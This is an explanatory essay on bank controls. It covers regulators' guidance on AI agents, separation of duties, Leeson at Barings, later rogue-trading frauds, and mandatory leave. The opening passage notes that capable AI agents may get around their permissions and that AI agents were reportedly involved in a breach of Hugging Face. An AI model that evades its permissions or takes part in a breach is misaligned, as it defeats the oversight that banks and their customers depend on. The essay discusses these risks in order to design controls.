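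American supervisors were slower to offer guidance. In June, Stanley (2026) wrote in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators had signalled that generative AI was moving too fast for definitive guidance, but that banks still had to manage its risks. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that by October three leading US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks about their use of advanced AI and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

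On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for AI, which it now calls "super intelligence". The framework suggests judging an agent by the possible consequences of its actions, its autonomy and its human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple agent that can initiate transactions may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This fits the logic of access rights, but permissions describe only what an agent is supposed to be able to do, and a capable agent may find a way around them that a simple one would not. Anand and colleagues mention that OpenAI's agents were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

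Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes how the framework applies to AI agents. Before deploying an agent, a bank may document who or what can invoke it, which systems it may enter and what actions it could take. A person may approve each action beforehand, or monitor the agent with the practical ability to intervene. Examiners may treat broad permissions as part of the attack surface, the openings available to an intruder. The framework places no new requirements on banks.

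Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, reports that banks were becoming more cautious about agents and suggests giving agents digital identities as a partial remedy. An agent that works under an employee's login has all of her rights, and the log cannot show which of them acted. If the agent has its own identity, the bank can give it narrower rights and suspend it without locking her out.

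Giving an agent its own identity can also make the separation of duties look better than it is. If Asha enters payments and instructs an agent that approves them, the list shows two users but she controls both steps. The bank should add the agent's permissions to those of everyone who can instruct or reconfigure it, as it would for a service account. It should be similarly cautious about relying on two agents built on the same model, because the same forged invoice may deceive both, much as all three of Citibank's reviewers shared the same mistaken belief about Flexcube. An agent may reasonably prepare a large wire, but a person who does not direct that agent should approve it.

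## Separating traders from settlement and accounting, and the failure at Barings

A bank keeps the front office, which trades, apart from the people who settle, value and account for the trades, because it has to find trading losses itself. A wrong payment usually hurts somebody who will complain, but when a trader loses the bank's own money, nobody outside the bank has a reason to complain, since the people on the other side of the trades have gained.

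### How five departments handle one trade

Suppose a trader notices that futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese share prices, are slightly cheaper in Singapore than in Osaka. The buyer of a future gains when the index rises and loses when it falls. On SIMEX, the Singapore futures exchange of the 1990s, each index point was worth ¥500 per contract. The trader buys 1,000 contracts in Singapore at 19,000 and sells an equal amount in Osaka at 19,010. This trade, known as arbitrage, locks in ten points, or ¥5 million, because any later loss in one city comes with an equal gain in the other.

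The trader enters both deals in the bank's system. He could invent the Osaka sale, which would leave the bank with a large bet on rising share prices that looked riskless in the books. He could also leave out a losing deal or misstate a price.

The back office confirms each deal with the other party. For a private contract with another bank, a clerk contacts that bank's back office and compares the terms. For a future, she compares her own bank's books with the exchange's daily statement, which would reveal any sale that was invented or any deal left out of the books. She must get the statement directly from the exchange, since a trader could forge one. The Association of Corporate Treasurers also recommends that front and back office staff have different reporting lines.

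The middle office values the confirmed position, using prices from the exchange or from other dealers. The price of a heavily traded future is public, but the trader may be the only person in the bank who claims to know what a rarely traded option is worth. He can then hide a loss by quoting a generous figure. The middle office also adds up the risk. With both halves of the arbitrage in place, a one-point move in the Nikkei costs the bank nothing. If the Osaka half does not exist, the bank gains or loses ¥500,000 for every point the index moves.

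The finance department works out how much of the profit came from price changes on existing positions, how much from new deals and how much from fees. A trader who reports ¥500 million from a day's arbitrage must have done a hundred deals like the one above or found a gap of 1,000 points, and finance can check the records for either. This check also exposes a trader whose profits are real but come from unauthorised risks.

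Treasury supplies the cash that the bank must pay to an exchange, which requires a deposit against each open position (initial margin) and collects each day's losses (variation margin). If the index falls 1,000 points, the bank owes ¥500 million in Singapore and collects about the same in Osaka. Treasury may have to lend the money for a day or two, but arbitrage should not need continued funding beyond the deposits. Before paying, treasury can recalculate the margin from the positions the trader has reported. A request for more than that amount suggests that he has unreported positions. This check is hard to evade because a trader who records false profits still needs cash from treasury to pay the exchange.

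### Nick Leeson's two jobs

Barings, a London merchant bank, sent Nick Leeson, a settlements clerk, to its Singapore futures subsidiary in 1992. Leeson ran the back office there, soon began trading on the floor of the Singapore exchange, SIMEX, as well, and kept both jobs until the bank collapsed in February 1995. Earlier in 1992, a British regulator had found a false statement about unpaid court debts in his application to deal in London. Barings withdrew the application, but nobody told SIMEX, according to Outlook's *Lessons From Leeson*.

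The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision produced the official British account of the collapse, *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Singapore's finance ministry appointed its own inspectors, the Price Waterhouse accountants Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, who reported that October.

Leeson was authorized to execute clients' orders and to carry out the arbitrage described above, which Barings called switching. *Not Just One Man*, a case study based on the British inquiry, explains that he had no permission to sell options or bet on the direction of the market. He did so almost from the start, and lost money.

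Leeson kept the bets in account 88888, which he opened in July 1992 as an error account. Brokers use error accounts to hold mistaken or unmatched trades until a compliance officer has investigated them. At Leeson's request, a systems consultant removed 88888 from the daily reports to London. The Independent reported that Leeson also told staff to shred one copy of the account's paperwork and give him the other. SIMEX's system listed the account as a client account of Barings in London, so any clerk who compared SIMEX's records with Barings' could have asked which client it belonged to.

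Leeson traded with himself to show profits. SIMEX let a broker match a purchase by one of its accounts with a sale by another at the market price, after offering the trade to everyone else on the floor. Leeson matched account 88888 with the switching accounts, then had the settlement staff alter the prices in the subsidiary's books. On 23 January 1995, for instance, 88888 bought 3,000 Nikkei contracts from a switching account at 17,810, but the books gave an average price of 18,815. The 1,005-point difference added about ¥1.5 billion to the switching account's profit and the same amount to the losses in 88888. Five such trades within a week moved a net ¥2.2 billion.

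Leeson also had to make the account look empty whenever an accountant might examine it. *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, Maitland Chambers' summary of a later High Court judgment, describes how he did this. At the end of September 1992, he covered the deficit with a payment from London that arrived on 1 October, but recorded it as received the day before. In most months from February 1993, he arranged false entries that cancelled the balance at the month's end and disappeared the next day. He also sold options, whose buyers pay a premium in advance, and credited the premiums to 88888.

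By the end of 1992 the hidden loss was about £2 million. *Not Just One Man* reproduces the inquiry's figures for the following years:

| Period | Profit Leeson reported | Actual result | Cumulative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | −£21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | −£185 million | £208 million |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | −£619 million | £827 million |

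Barings planned to pay Leeson a £450,000 bonus for 1994. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) puts the group's capital at about £350 million at the end of that year, so Barings might have survived if it had found the losses then.

### The auditors' recommendation

Barings's internal auditors examined the Singapore office in the summer of 1994. They did not find the losses, but they identified the weakness that let Leeson hide them. In August they described his control of both the front and back offices as "an excessive concentration of powers" and warned that he could override the controls. They recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and signing off the reconciliations with SIMEX and with the subsidiary's banks. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told them that Leeson would give up these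 duties immediately. Leeson kept all of them, and no senior manager in London checked whether he had given them up.

The auditors also wanted an experienced person to run the Singapore back office. Senior managers replied that there was not enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager, even with some compliance duties added. Small offices often have too little work for a full-time post like this, but this one appeared to be earning almost half of the firm's profit that year.

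In an early draft of their report, the auditors proposed comparing the margin that SIMEX demanded with the cash that other Barings companies sent to Singapore. Leeson objected that this was unnecessary and cumbersome, a senior manager supported him, and the final report omitted the proposal. The comparison would have seriously threatened Leeson, because he was using the cash to support positions that London did not know about.

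### The money from London

At first, Leeson met SIMEX's demands with surplus margin he had collected from clients. By early 1994 he needed more, and began asking London for dollars without linking the requests to individual clients. London and Tokyo had sent a total of $354 million by the end of that year, and they sent another $835 million in the first two months of 1995. London's staff sent what he asked for, although they could have used the exchange's standard method to calculate how much margin his reported positions required, and would have found that he was asking for far too much.

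Several Barings staff noticed that Leeson's requests for margin money made little sense. From November 1994 he usually asked for a round sum, half for clients' positions and half for the bank's own. There was no reason for the two groups of positions to need equal margin on any given day, let alone most days. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, told the inquiry that he distrusted the figures but blamed poor bookkeeping. Brenda Granger, who managed futures settlements in London, said that she and her colleagues joked about sending somebody's mother to run the Singapore department because Leeson was so busy.

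Barings treated part of the money as advances to clients, so the credit department should have been involved. On 24 February 1995 the bank had about $540 million outstanding in Singapore for client positions and had recovered only about $50 million of it from clients. The credit department had set no limit on these advances and does not seem to have known who the clients were.

It was also unclear who was supposed to supervise Leeson. James Bax, the regional manager, thought Leeson answered to London for trading, and Jones thought his role in the subsidiary was only administrative. Mary Walz, a senior derivatives manager in London, thought a colleague in Tokyo watched Leeson's daily trading, while the colleague thought Walz did.

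### The last two months

By January 1995 Leeson had sold about 71,000 Nikkei options. He would keep the premiums if the index stayed near 19,000 or 20,000, but would lose heavily if it moved far in either direction. An earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January, and on 23 January the index fell 1,000 points. Leeson bought futures as the market fell, and by late February he held about 61,000 contracts, worth $7 billion, with no offsetting position in Osaka.

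Warnings also came from outside the bank. On 11 January SIMEX wrote to the subsidiary about a margin shortfall of about $116 million in account 88888, which it identified by number. Jones let Leeson draft the reply. The Osaka exchange published members' positions every week, so rivals could see how much Barings had bought there. On 27 January the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, asked Barings about its positions. Senior managers felt reassured because they believed equal sales in Singapore covered the purchases in Osaka.

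In the same month the external auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, found that ¥7.8 billion (about $83 million) was missing. Leeson said an American firm owed the money, and he supplied forged documents, one of which was headed "Nick and Lisa" by his home fax machine. The Singapore inspectors accused Bax and Peter Norris, the chief executive of the investment bank, of concealing the importance of the discrepancy and discouraging an independent investigation. Both men denied it, but the inspectors did not believe them, according to The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*. The Taipei Times (2005) reported that Britain later banned both from serving as company directors for four years.

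In February Tony Railton, a settlements clerk from London, went through the Singapore accounts and could not make them balance. Leeson left a meeting with him on 23 February and fled the country. The Independent's *Barings 'conspiracy' obstructed rescue* quotes the Singapore inspectors, who pointed out that Barings staff then took only hours to find the account that management had supposedly missed for three years.

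Barings went into administration on 26 February, and the Dutch group ING bought it for £1. The cost of closing the positions raised the loss from £827 million to £927 million. That was more than two and a half times Barings' capital as reported by the Reserve Bank of Australia, and it also exceeded the higher figure of £560 million reported by The Independent. A Singapore court sentenced Leeson to six and a half years in prison.

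### The checks that would have exposed him

Leeson needed several deceptions at once, and each of them was open to a different check:

| What Leeson did | The check that would have exposed it | What happened at Barings |
|---|---|---|
| Held secret trades in 88888 | The back office compares every account with SIMEX's statement | Leeson ran the back office |
| Altered the prices of trades between accounts | The back office takes prices from the exchange's record | Settlement staff followed his instructions |
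| Emptied the account at month-ends | An independent reconciler examines the dates of payments and reversed entries | Leeson signed off the reconciliations |
| Reported open bets as hedged | The middle office checks both halves against the exchanges' records | The risk reports used Leeson's own data |
| Reported high profits from low-risk trades | Finance traces the profit to particular trades | Managers did not know which contracts the profit came from |
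| Requested margin for secret positions | Treasury recalculates the margin before paying | London paid despite its doubts |

The CFO's *Rogue traders beware* (1998) concentrated on the missing middle office, but a middle office would also have needed to get its own data from the exchanges. If it had relied on figures from Leeson's back office, it would have calculated the risk of positions that he had made up.

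The profits should have worried managers even without better data. Arbitrage between two exchanges is simple, and competition should keep its profits small. Managers assumed most of the arbitrage profit came from Nikkei futures, but in 1994 Leeson reported only about $7 million from those and about $37 million from Japanese government bond futures. Peter Baring, the chairman, told the inquiry he had found the earnings "pleasantly surprising".

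### Whether separation alone would have been enough

Meyer (2000), then a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued in *Why risk management is important for global financial institutions* that separating the business line from risk management and control "alone could have saved Barings". The claim is convincing for 1992. A settlements manager who did not work for Leeson would have received SIMEX's statements, seen an account that was missing from the reports to London, and asked about it while the loss was still around £2 million. The manager would have needed no special knowledge of derivatives to do this.

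The High Court saw less danger in 2003, in a case that the Singapore subsidiary brought against Deloitte & Touche, its auditors for 1992 and 1993. The judge found that small Singapore brokers commonly put one person in charge of both the front and back offices, and that doing so raised the risk of unauthorized trading only minimally. (Singapore has since prohibited chief dealers at futures firms from running settlement, according to Outlook.) The finding weakens Meyer's argument less than it might seem to, because the judge was considering what an auditor should have suspected in advance. Most people who hold both jobs are presumably honest, and separation matters in the rare case where someone is not.

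The judge found that Deloitte had been negligent, but held that its negligence was no longer an effective cause of the losses by the end of April 1994, because Barings' management should by then have investigated the dollar funding and detected the fraud itself. That date was about four months before the internal auditors recommended separating the duties. The judge also reduced the damages by 50% to 80%, depending on the period, for the subsidiary's own fault.

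The conduct of London's treasury and settlements staff is the best evidence against relying on separation alone. They did not work for Leeson, and he could not alter their records. Throughout, London received a file of margin data that still included account 88888. The staff suspected that the funding requests were wrong but paid them anyway. The Singapore inspectors concluded that Barings could probably have avoided collapse by acting at any time before February 1995. They considered it "hardly crucial" whether managers knew about account 88888, because any real investigation of the funding would have led to it. Tschoegl (2000), in *The Key to Risk Management*, likewise attributed the losses at Barings, Daiwa Bank and the Sumitomo trading company to management failures rather than to bad luck or complexity.

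Separation would therefore probably have saved Barings if the bank had introduced it at the start, but by late 1994 it would have been less certain to work. A new settlements manager would have had to accuse the firm's most admired trader and persuade superiors to act. Those superiors had already let an audit recommendation lapse and would soon let Leeson answer the exchange's letter about his own account. Treasury could more simply have refused to send margin until its staff could reproduce the figure from reported positions. This would have cut off Leeson's main source of cash even while he held both jobs.

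## Why rogue trading continued after the offices were separated

Nick Leeson ran the office that should have checked his trades. In the later cases, the banks had separate back offices, but traders still hid their losses for months or years.

### Allfirst: the calls to Asia that nobody made

John Rusnak, a currency trader in Baltimore, lost $691.2 million at Allfirst, an American regional bank owned by Allied Irish Banks. The fraud probably began in 1997 and lasted until February 2002. The two banks' boards commissioned an inquiry, which produced Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell Lipton's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002). The report is detailed but preliminary, because the investigators had only 30 days and Rusnak refused to speak to them.

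Rusnak bet that the yen would rise, and it fell. To hide the loss, he invented pairs of options. For example, he might record that Allfirst had sold an option to a bank in Tokyo for $10 million and bought a similar one from the same bank for $10 million. The two payments cancelled out, so no cash had to move. The option he had "sold" expired the same day, which removed the liability from the books, but the one he had "bought" lasted about a month. Allfirst's books then showed a $10 million asset that did not exist, enough to hide a real loss of the same size. When the remaining option was about to expire, Rusnak replaced it with another pair.

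Anyone who understood options could have seen that the pairs made no sense. An option with a month to run should cost more than one that expires today, and the Tokyo bank was supposedly letting valuable options lapse.

Allfirst's policy was to confirm every trade with the other party. The employee responsible for confirming Rusnak's trades did not confirm his paired trades with Asian banks, apparently because Rusnak had argued that this was unnecessary when no net cash changed hands. Confirming them would also have meant telephoning Asia in the middle of the night. The employee said that more senior staff had agreed to the exception at a meeting in early 2000. The investigators could not corroborate this, and the practice of not confirming them had begun well before then.

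Rusnak also influenced the figures the middle office used. Its main measure of his risk was value at risk, an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed on only about one day in a hundred. The employee who calculated it used a spreadsheet that took some of its data from Rusnak's own computer, including trades he claimed to have made late in the day. He used these late entries on 52 of the 58 days investigators sampled. The employee did not check whether the trades appeared in the next day's records, which would have removed them from the calculation.

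The exchange rates for valuing Rusnak's positions came through his own computer. In July 2000 a risk analyst wrote that this was "a failed procedure" and that traders could manipulate the rates. A colleague told her that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a separate data feed to the back office. In the spring of 2001 she and her successor found that the spreadsheet cells for the yen and the euro had been diverted from the proper source. Rusnak had used this weakness to falsify his results, but the bank did not fix it until October, and even then nobody checked whether he had exploited it.

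The auditors were unlucky as well as careless. In August 2000 they tested 25 transactions for proper confirmation, but only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. About half of the 63 currency options on the books were false, so testing a second option would have raised the chance of finding a false one to about 75%.

Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell Lipton found that the front, middle and back offices had separate heads, but all three reported to the treasurer, David Cronin, who was also responsible for trading profits. When the offices disagreed, Cronin too often deferred to Bob Ray, who ran the front office. Rusnak berated back-office employees and, according to documents from the time, threatened to have them fired. The head of the back office collected staff emails about Rusnak's behaviour and took them to Cronin, who called a meeting and asked everyone to be respectful.

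In December 2001 a back-office supervisor noticed two trade tickets without confirmations on the employee's desk. He pointed out that the options expired on different dates and so did not offset each other, and he says he ordered the employee to confirm them. He assumed the employee had done so. On 30 January he found two more such tickets, and a search turned up 12 unconfirmed trades. This time the employee telephoned the Asian banks, which said they had no such options or did not trade them.

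Rusnak produced 12 written confirmations, which he had forged on his computer and kept in a file named "fake docs". The back office thought they looked false and insisted on confirming the trades by telephone. Ray agreed that the documents looked odd, but warned that Rusnak might resign and that losing his profits would mean job cuts in the back office. Rusnak did not come to work the following Monday.

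The hidden loss grew from $89.8 million at the end of 1999 to $300.8 million a year later, so more than half of the final loss came after the risk analyst had written her warning.

### National Australia Bank: checking that two false entries matched

In January 2004, National Australia Bank announced that four traders on its currency options desk had hidden losses. It first estimated the loss at A$185 million, then added A$175 million after revaluing the desk's positions, according to East & Partners' *NAB confirms $360 million FX loss* (2004). PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), hired by the bank to investigate, found that the traders had manipulated results since September 2001, according to Finextra's *NAB purges staff as PwC rogue trading report slams systems and culture*.

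The traders recorded false trades with other desks in the bank. Internal trades are convenient for a fraudster because there is no outside party to disown them. According to *Internal control of derivatives* (Rajwade, 2004), the back office believed its job was to check that the two sides of an internal trade were equal and opposite, not that the trade was valid. A trader could pass that check by inventing both sides. By October 2003 the back office had stopped checking internal trades, so a trader needed to invent only one side, and the losses grew quickly from then on.

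The traders also exploited a gap between the bank's calculation of the day's profit and the start of the back office's checks. They could enter a false trade before the calculation and remove it before the checks began.

The bank's risk system produced warnings. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, found that line managers ignored them and that controls had failed "at every level", according to *NAB releases Apra report*. APRA also criticized a culture that put profit first. Several junior employees eventually reported the losses to management.

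One of the bank's directors, Catherine Walter, disputed PwC's independence. In letters published by the Parliament of Australia, she pointed out that PwC had reported to the bank in May 2002 on why the Allied Irish case did not apply to the bank. Her objection is reasonable, but the main findings don't depend on PwC alone. APRA's own investigation identified similar problems, according to National Australia Bank's *Annual Financial Report 2004* (2004).

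The bank dismissed the four traders and four senior managers, and its chairman and chief executive also left. APRA required 81 remedial actions. It also raised the bank's capital target to 10% and withdrew permission for the bank to use its own models to set capital for market risk, according to Finextra's *NAB ordered to urgently review IT systems*.

### Société Générale: more than seventy alerts

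Jérôme Kerviel worked on an arbitrage desk in Paris, but instead of offsetting his trades he made large one-way bets on European share prices. He began with small amounts in 2005, according to a preliminary inquiry reported in eWeek's *Report Suggests Société Générale Bank Controls Subverted* (2008). By January 2008 his positions were worth about €50 billion, more than Société Générale's market value.

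Société Générale lost about €6.4 billion when it closed Jérôme Kerviel's unauthorised positions in January 2008. Kerviel had made about €1.5 billion from unauthorised trades in 2007, which reduced the total loss to €4.9 billion. He had to hide that gain as carefully as a loss, because his authorised trades could not have earned that much.

His simplest method was to enter a false trade that appeared to offset a real one. He favoured trades with other parts of the bank, and trades with a start date some way off, because the back office would not seek confirmation of those until later. Before a confirmation or payment fell due, he cancelled the false trade and entered another. He also invented pairs of trades to create false profits or losses. For example, recording a purchase of two million shares at €60 and a sale of the same shares at €50 would hide a gain of €20 million. Finally, he misused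 accounting adjustments meant for correcting errors in valuation models, making them during the month and reversing them before the month-end checks.

Société Générale's internal inspection report, *Mission Green* (2008), describes these methods and records that he forged emails on seven occasions to support his explanations.

The false entries caused discrepancies, and the inspectors counted more than 70 alerts between 2006 and January 2008 from departments that included settlement, accounting and risk. Typically, an employee saw a trade with a missing counterparty or an implausible value and asked Kerviel about it. He might reply that he had made a mistake, then cancel or correct the entry. Once the records agreed, the employee closed the query. This is a sensible way to deal with typing errors, which cause most discrepancies on a busy trading desk, but it also let Kerviel dispose of the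 evidence. Colleagues in other departments did not know how many similar explanations he had given.

Eurex, the German futures exchange, also questioned Kerviel's trading in a letter to the bank in November 2007. The bank's compliance staff relied on explanations from him and his desk when they replied.

Société Générale's inspectors concluded that staff seldom broke the procedures but did not systematically check more than the procedures required. International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth* quotes their overall finding that the controls were mostly carried out correctly but did not identify the fraud before 18 January 2008. An employee told to resolve a difference between two systems could therefore do the job properly without finding out whether the trade was real. The procedures also assigned nobody to review traders who cancelled or altered an unusual number of trades,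 and the limits on the desk's net risk did not cap the gross size of its positions.

The bank's inspectors had some reason to be lenient toward its staff, but PwC, which also reviewed the controls, blamed how the bank had allocated its resources. Trading in the equities division had grown faster than the support and control departments, creating a "mismatch" between them, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*. An employee with many discrepancies to resolve has a good reason to accept any explanation that settles one of them.

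Kerviel's supervisors were poorly placed to make up for this. His immediate manager left in January 2007, and the desk went more than two months without a replacement, while Kerviel's positions grew sharply. The new manager had little trading experience and did not examine Kerviel's activity closely. Kerviel insisted that his superiors knew what he was doing, which they denied to police and prosecutors, according to Mediapart. If he was right, the case involved tolerated risk-taking as well as deception. His claim does not explain why he needed forged emails, although his managers could have ignored the problem without knowing how large it was.

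The inspectors also suspected that a trading assistant had helped Kerviel by entering almost 15% of the false trades, according to Mail & Guardian's *SocGen rogue trader may have had accomplice* (2008). They could not question the assistant because of the criminal investigation, and the investigating judges later sent only Kerviel to trial.

Société Générale discovered the fraud in January 2008 through a calculation that had little to do with Kerviel's desk. Staff were working out how much capital the bank needed in case its trading partners defaulted, and found an abnormally large exposure to a small broker. The exposure came from false trades that Kerviel had entered to hide his 2007 profit. He said he had named the wrong counterparty, then replaced the broker with a large bank. This time Société Générale asked that bank, which did not recognize the trades. Investigators found the real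 positions within two days.

France's banking commission fined Société Générale €4 million in July 2008. In 2010 a Paris court convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data. It sentenced him to three years in prison, with two more suspended, and ordered him to repay the whole €4.9 billion. The country's highest court upheld the conviction in 2014 but quashed the damages because the lower courts had not taken account of the bank's own failings. In 2016 an appeal court in Versailles set the damages at €1 million.

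### UBS: a back office that existed to help

In March 2008, weeks after Kerviel's losses became public, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, advised firms on preventing unauthorised trading. Three and a half years later, Kweku Adoboli lost about $2.3 billion at the London branch of the Swiss bank UBS. He traded exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that investors can buy and sell like a single share. Like Kerviel, he had worked in trade support before he became a trader and was supposed to hedge his positions.

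Most of the loss came from bets on share index futures in the summer of 2011. Adoboli made the bets look hedged by recording false trades in exchange-traded funds with settlement dates well in the future. He also entered false internal trades and recorded real trades late. When a false trade approached settlement, he could cancel it or replace it with one due later.

UBS required staff to confirm equity trades with the other party if settlement was more than 15 days away. In its report for the third quarter of 2011, UBS acknowledged that this control had not been operating. It also found that its checks on internal trades were ineffective, including the requirement that a supervisor review cancellations and changes.

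The FSA's final notice of November 2012 describes how UBS's operations staff saw their main role as helping the front office trade efficiently, and therefore concentrated on processing trades and did not challenge the traders enough. This is understandable, because the desk complains the same day if a genuine trade settles late, but a clerk who lets a false trade pass may never hear about it. The computer system made challenges harder by allowing traders to book internal trades with too little detail, and UBS had no effective way to detect trades at prices far from the market.

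Finance staff faced a similar choice when the desk's results looked wrong. They could suspend a gain or loss, which meant leaving it out of the reported result until someone explained it. The desk asked them to suspend a total of $1.6 billion, and they agreed without challenging the requests or telling more senior managers. The desk was supposed to run little risk, so the size of the sum alone should have prompted an investigation. Managers also did not investigate why the desk had become much more profitable than its reported positions could explain.

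Supervision was also weak. No one was disciplined when the desk exceeded its risk limits, so the traders learned that the limits were flexible. From April 2011, Adoboli's line manager was in New York, several time zones away from the trading.

An accountant eventually pressed Adoboli about trades that did not reconcile. On 14 September 2011 Adoboli left the office and emailed the accountant, admitting that the trades were false. Police arrested him early the next morning. At his trial he said that his superiors had encouraged him to take risks and that colleagues knew about his methods. The jury convicted him of two counts of fraud but acquitted him of four counts of false accounting, and the judge sentenced him to seven years in prison.

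The FSA fined UBS £29.7 million, after a 30% discount for settling early. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, restricted acquisitions and new business at the investment bank until UBS had fixed its controls. UBS's chief executive, Oswald Grübel, had already resigned. The fine was about 2% of the trading loss, so the loss gave UBS a much stronger reason to improve its controls than the fine did.

### Macquarie and a warning from India

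A similar but much smaller fraud took place in London after the one at UBS. In November 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the FSA's successors, fined the London branch of the Australian bank Macquarie about £13 million. Travis Klein, a junior trader on its metals and bulk commodities desk, had recorded more than 400 fictitious trades between June 2020 and February 2022 to hide his losses. Closing the resulting positions cost the bank about $58 million.

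The FCA found that Klein could bypass controls because of significant weaknesses in Macquarie's systems, some of which the bank had already been told about. The regulator banned Klein from working in financial services. The losses were small for a bank of Macquarie's size, but the false trades went unnoticed for 20 months, a long time for a bank that could have learned from the Kerviel and Adoboli cases.

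In March 2025 IndusInd Bank, a private Indian lender, disclosed a problem with derivative trades between its own desks. It had accounted for them incorrectly, especially when it ended them early, and so had recorded profits that did not exist. An outside review put the damage at about 19.6 billion rupees, or roughly $230 million. The chief executive and deputy chief executive resigned that April. This was an accounting failure rather than one trader's secret bet, but internal trades had also been a weak point at National Australia Bank and UBS.

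### Where the checks failed

The table compares the five trading cases:

| Bank | Loss and duration | Check on paper | Why it failed | How the fraud emerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allfirst (2002) | $691 million; about five years | Confirm every trade | An employee skipped pairs of Asian options | A supervisor insisted on telephone calls |
| National Australia Bank (2004) | A$360 million; over two years | Check internal trades | Staff tested whether entries matched, then stopped checking | Junior employees reported it |
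| Société Générale (2008) | €4.9 billion; over two years | Investigate discrepancies | Staff accepted the trader's explanations and corrections | A capital calculation, then a call to the counterparty |
| UBS (2011) | $2.3 billion; most of it within months | Confirm trades with distant settlement dates | The control was not operating | An accountant pressed the trader |
| Macquarie (2024) | $58 million; 20 months | Monitor recorded trades | The bank left known weaknesses unrepaired | The bank discovered the false trades |

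(The years for the first four banks are those in which the fraud emerged. For Macquarie it is the year of the fine.)

These cases are selected failures, and nobody has counted the frauds that separate back offices prevented or the small ones they stopped before a regulator took an interest, so the cases cannot show how often separation fails. They also do not show that separation is useless, since people outside the front office exposed the frauds at Allfirst, Société Générale and UBS, although very late.

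The cases show that a back office can be separate on the organization chart but lack the status to challenge a trader. Rusnak had no formal control over the back office, but its staff believed that managers favoured traders because traders made the money. UBS's operations staff already saw their role as helping the desk, so nobody needed to bully them. At both banks, employees risked annoying someone important if they held up a trade and were unlikely to suffer for letting it through.

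Even with more authority, Société Générale's back office would still have needed a report on cancelled trades, and UBS's staff would still have had to carry out the confirmations. Banks also cannot treat every discrepancy as a suspected fraud, because most are innocent and the genuine trades have to settle on time.

A bank can set rules that work even when control staff are reluctant to challenge traders. It can exclude a trade from the trader's profit and risk figures until the other party confirms it, and forbid staff to close a query on the trader's word alone. It can automatically refer repeated cancellations to a manager whose bonus does not depend on the desk's results. For internal trades, someone independent of the trader who entered the trade must confirm the other side.

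Those powers would have mattered most at Allfirst and Société Générale. Rusnak's false options had survived for years at Allfirst, and Kerviel had explained away more than 70 alerts at Société Générale. Both schemes collapsed within days once somebody simply asked the supposed counterparty whether the trades existed.

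## Mandatory block leave

Jérôme Kerviel could explain away alerts because colleagues brought their questions to him. Block leave is meant to direct such questions to someone else while the employee is away. A colleague opens the employee's post, answers the telephone and deals with whatever falls due.

### Frauds that need upkeep

Suppose a loan clerk steals a borrower's $2,000 repayment. The borrower would complain if the bank called the loan overdue, so the clerk credits the loan with a second borrower's repayment. Now the second loan is short, and she needs a third borrower's money to cover it. Accountants call this lapping. Even if the clerk steals only once, she has to make another false entry every few days until she puts the money back.

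The FDIC's *Bank Fraud and Insider Abuse* (2025) lists warning signs for examiners, including lapping among banks that sell each other shares in loans. It also lists insiders who keep an unusual number of customer files in their own offices or insist on handling certain overdue loans personally. These habits can be innocent, but they also keep colleagues away from the records and customers that could reveal a fraud.

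Supervisors argue that most embezzlement requires the embezzler to be continually present. In its *Two-Week Absence Policy* (1985), a letter answering an enquiry, California's banking regulator (now the Department of Financial Protection and Innovation) wrote that an embezzler usually has to be there to manipulate records and respond to customers. The FDIC's *Management and Internal Control Evaluation* (2025), a set of procedures for examiners, gives almost the same explanation and calls leave policies "highly effective".

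Neither regulator cites evidence for this belief, and nor does the Federal Reserve. It presumably comes from experience with frauds that banks have discovered, which may not be typical. A fraud that needs attention every few days can be exposed when the perpetrator is off sick, while one that needs no attention may never be discovered. The share of frauds that depend on the perpetrator's constant presence could therefore be lower than supervisors think.

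### The Federal Reserve's conditions

The best-known American guidance on block leave is SR 96-37, which the Federal Reserve issued in December 1996 for the banks it supervises. The covering letter refers to recent trading losses caused by illegal activities. Under the guidance, each bank should identify its main risks before it writes a leave policy. Sensitive positions include those of people who can execute transactions, sign for the bank, access its books, or influence others to do any of these. Traders and wire transfer staff need particular attention, especially if they also reconcile accounts.

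Employees in these positions should be absent for at least two consecutive weeks. The absence must also be long enough for all pending transactions to clear and for someone independent to monitor the transactions that the employee normally starts or processes. Two weeks is therefore too short if some transactions take three weeks to clear.

The bank must cut off remote access during the absence, or the loan clerk could post her next false credit while away. Colleagues must not carry out her instructions either. She could ask a friend at work to move a payment that had "gone to the wrong loan", and he might think he was correcting a mistake.

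The Federal Reserve considers it most important that another employee process the absent person's daily work. If the stand-in leaves difficult items until the employee returns, an employee who is hiding a fraud can make the next false entry then. The FDIC warns that the benefits of mandatory leave are "substantially, if not totally, eroded" if nobody takes over the duties. An FDIC examination report, apparently a specimen with invented names, criticizes a bank whose executive vice president came back every day of a two-week vacation to reconcile an account, so nobody else looked at it.

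Managers may grant exceptions, but they should document each one and tell the internal auditors who received it and why. The auditors need this information because an employee with something to hide may also have a good excuse for not taking leave, such as being the only person who understands a system. A bank can move an employee to other work instead of requiring leave, and a small bank may rotate assignments continuously if required absences would be too great a burden.

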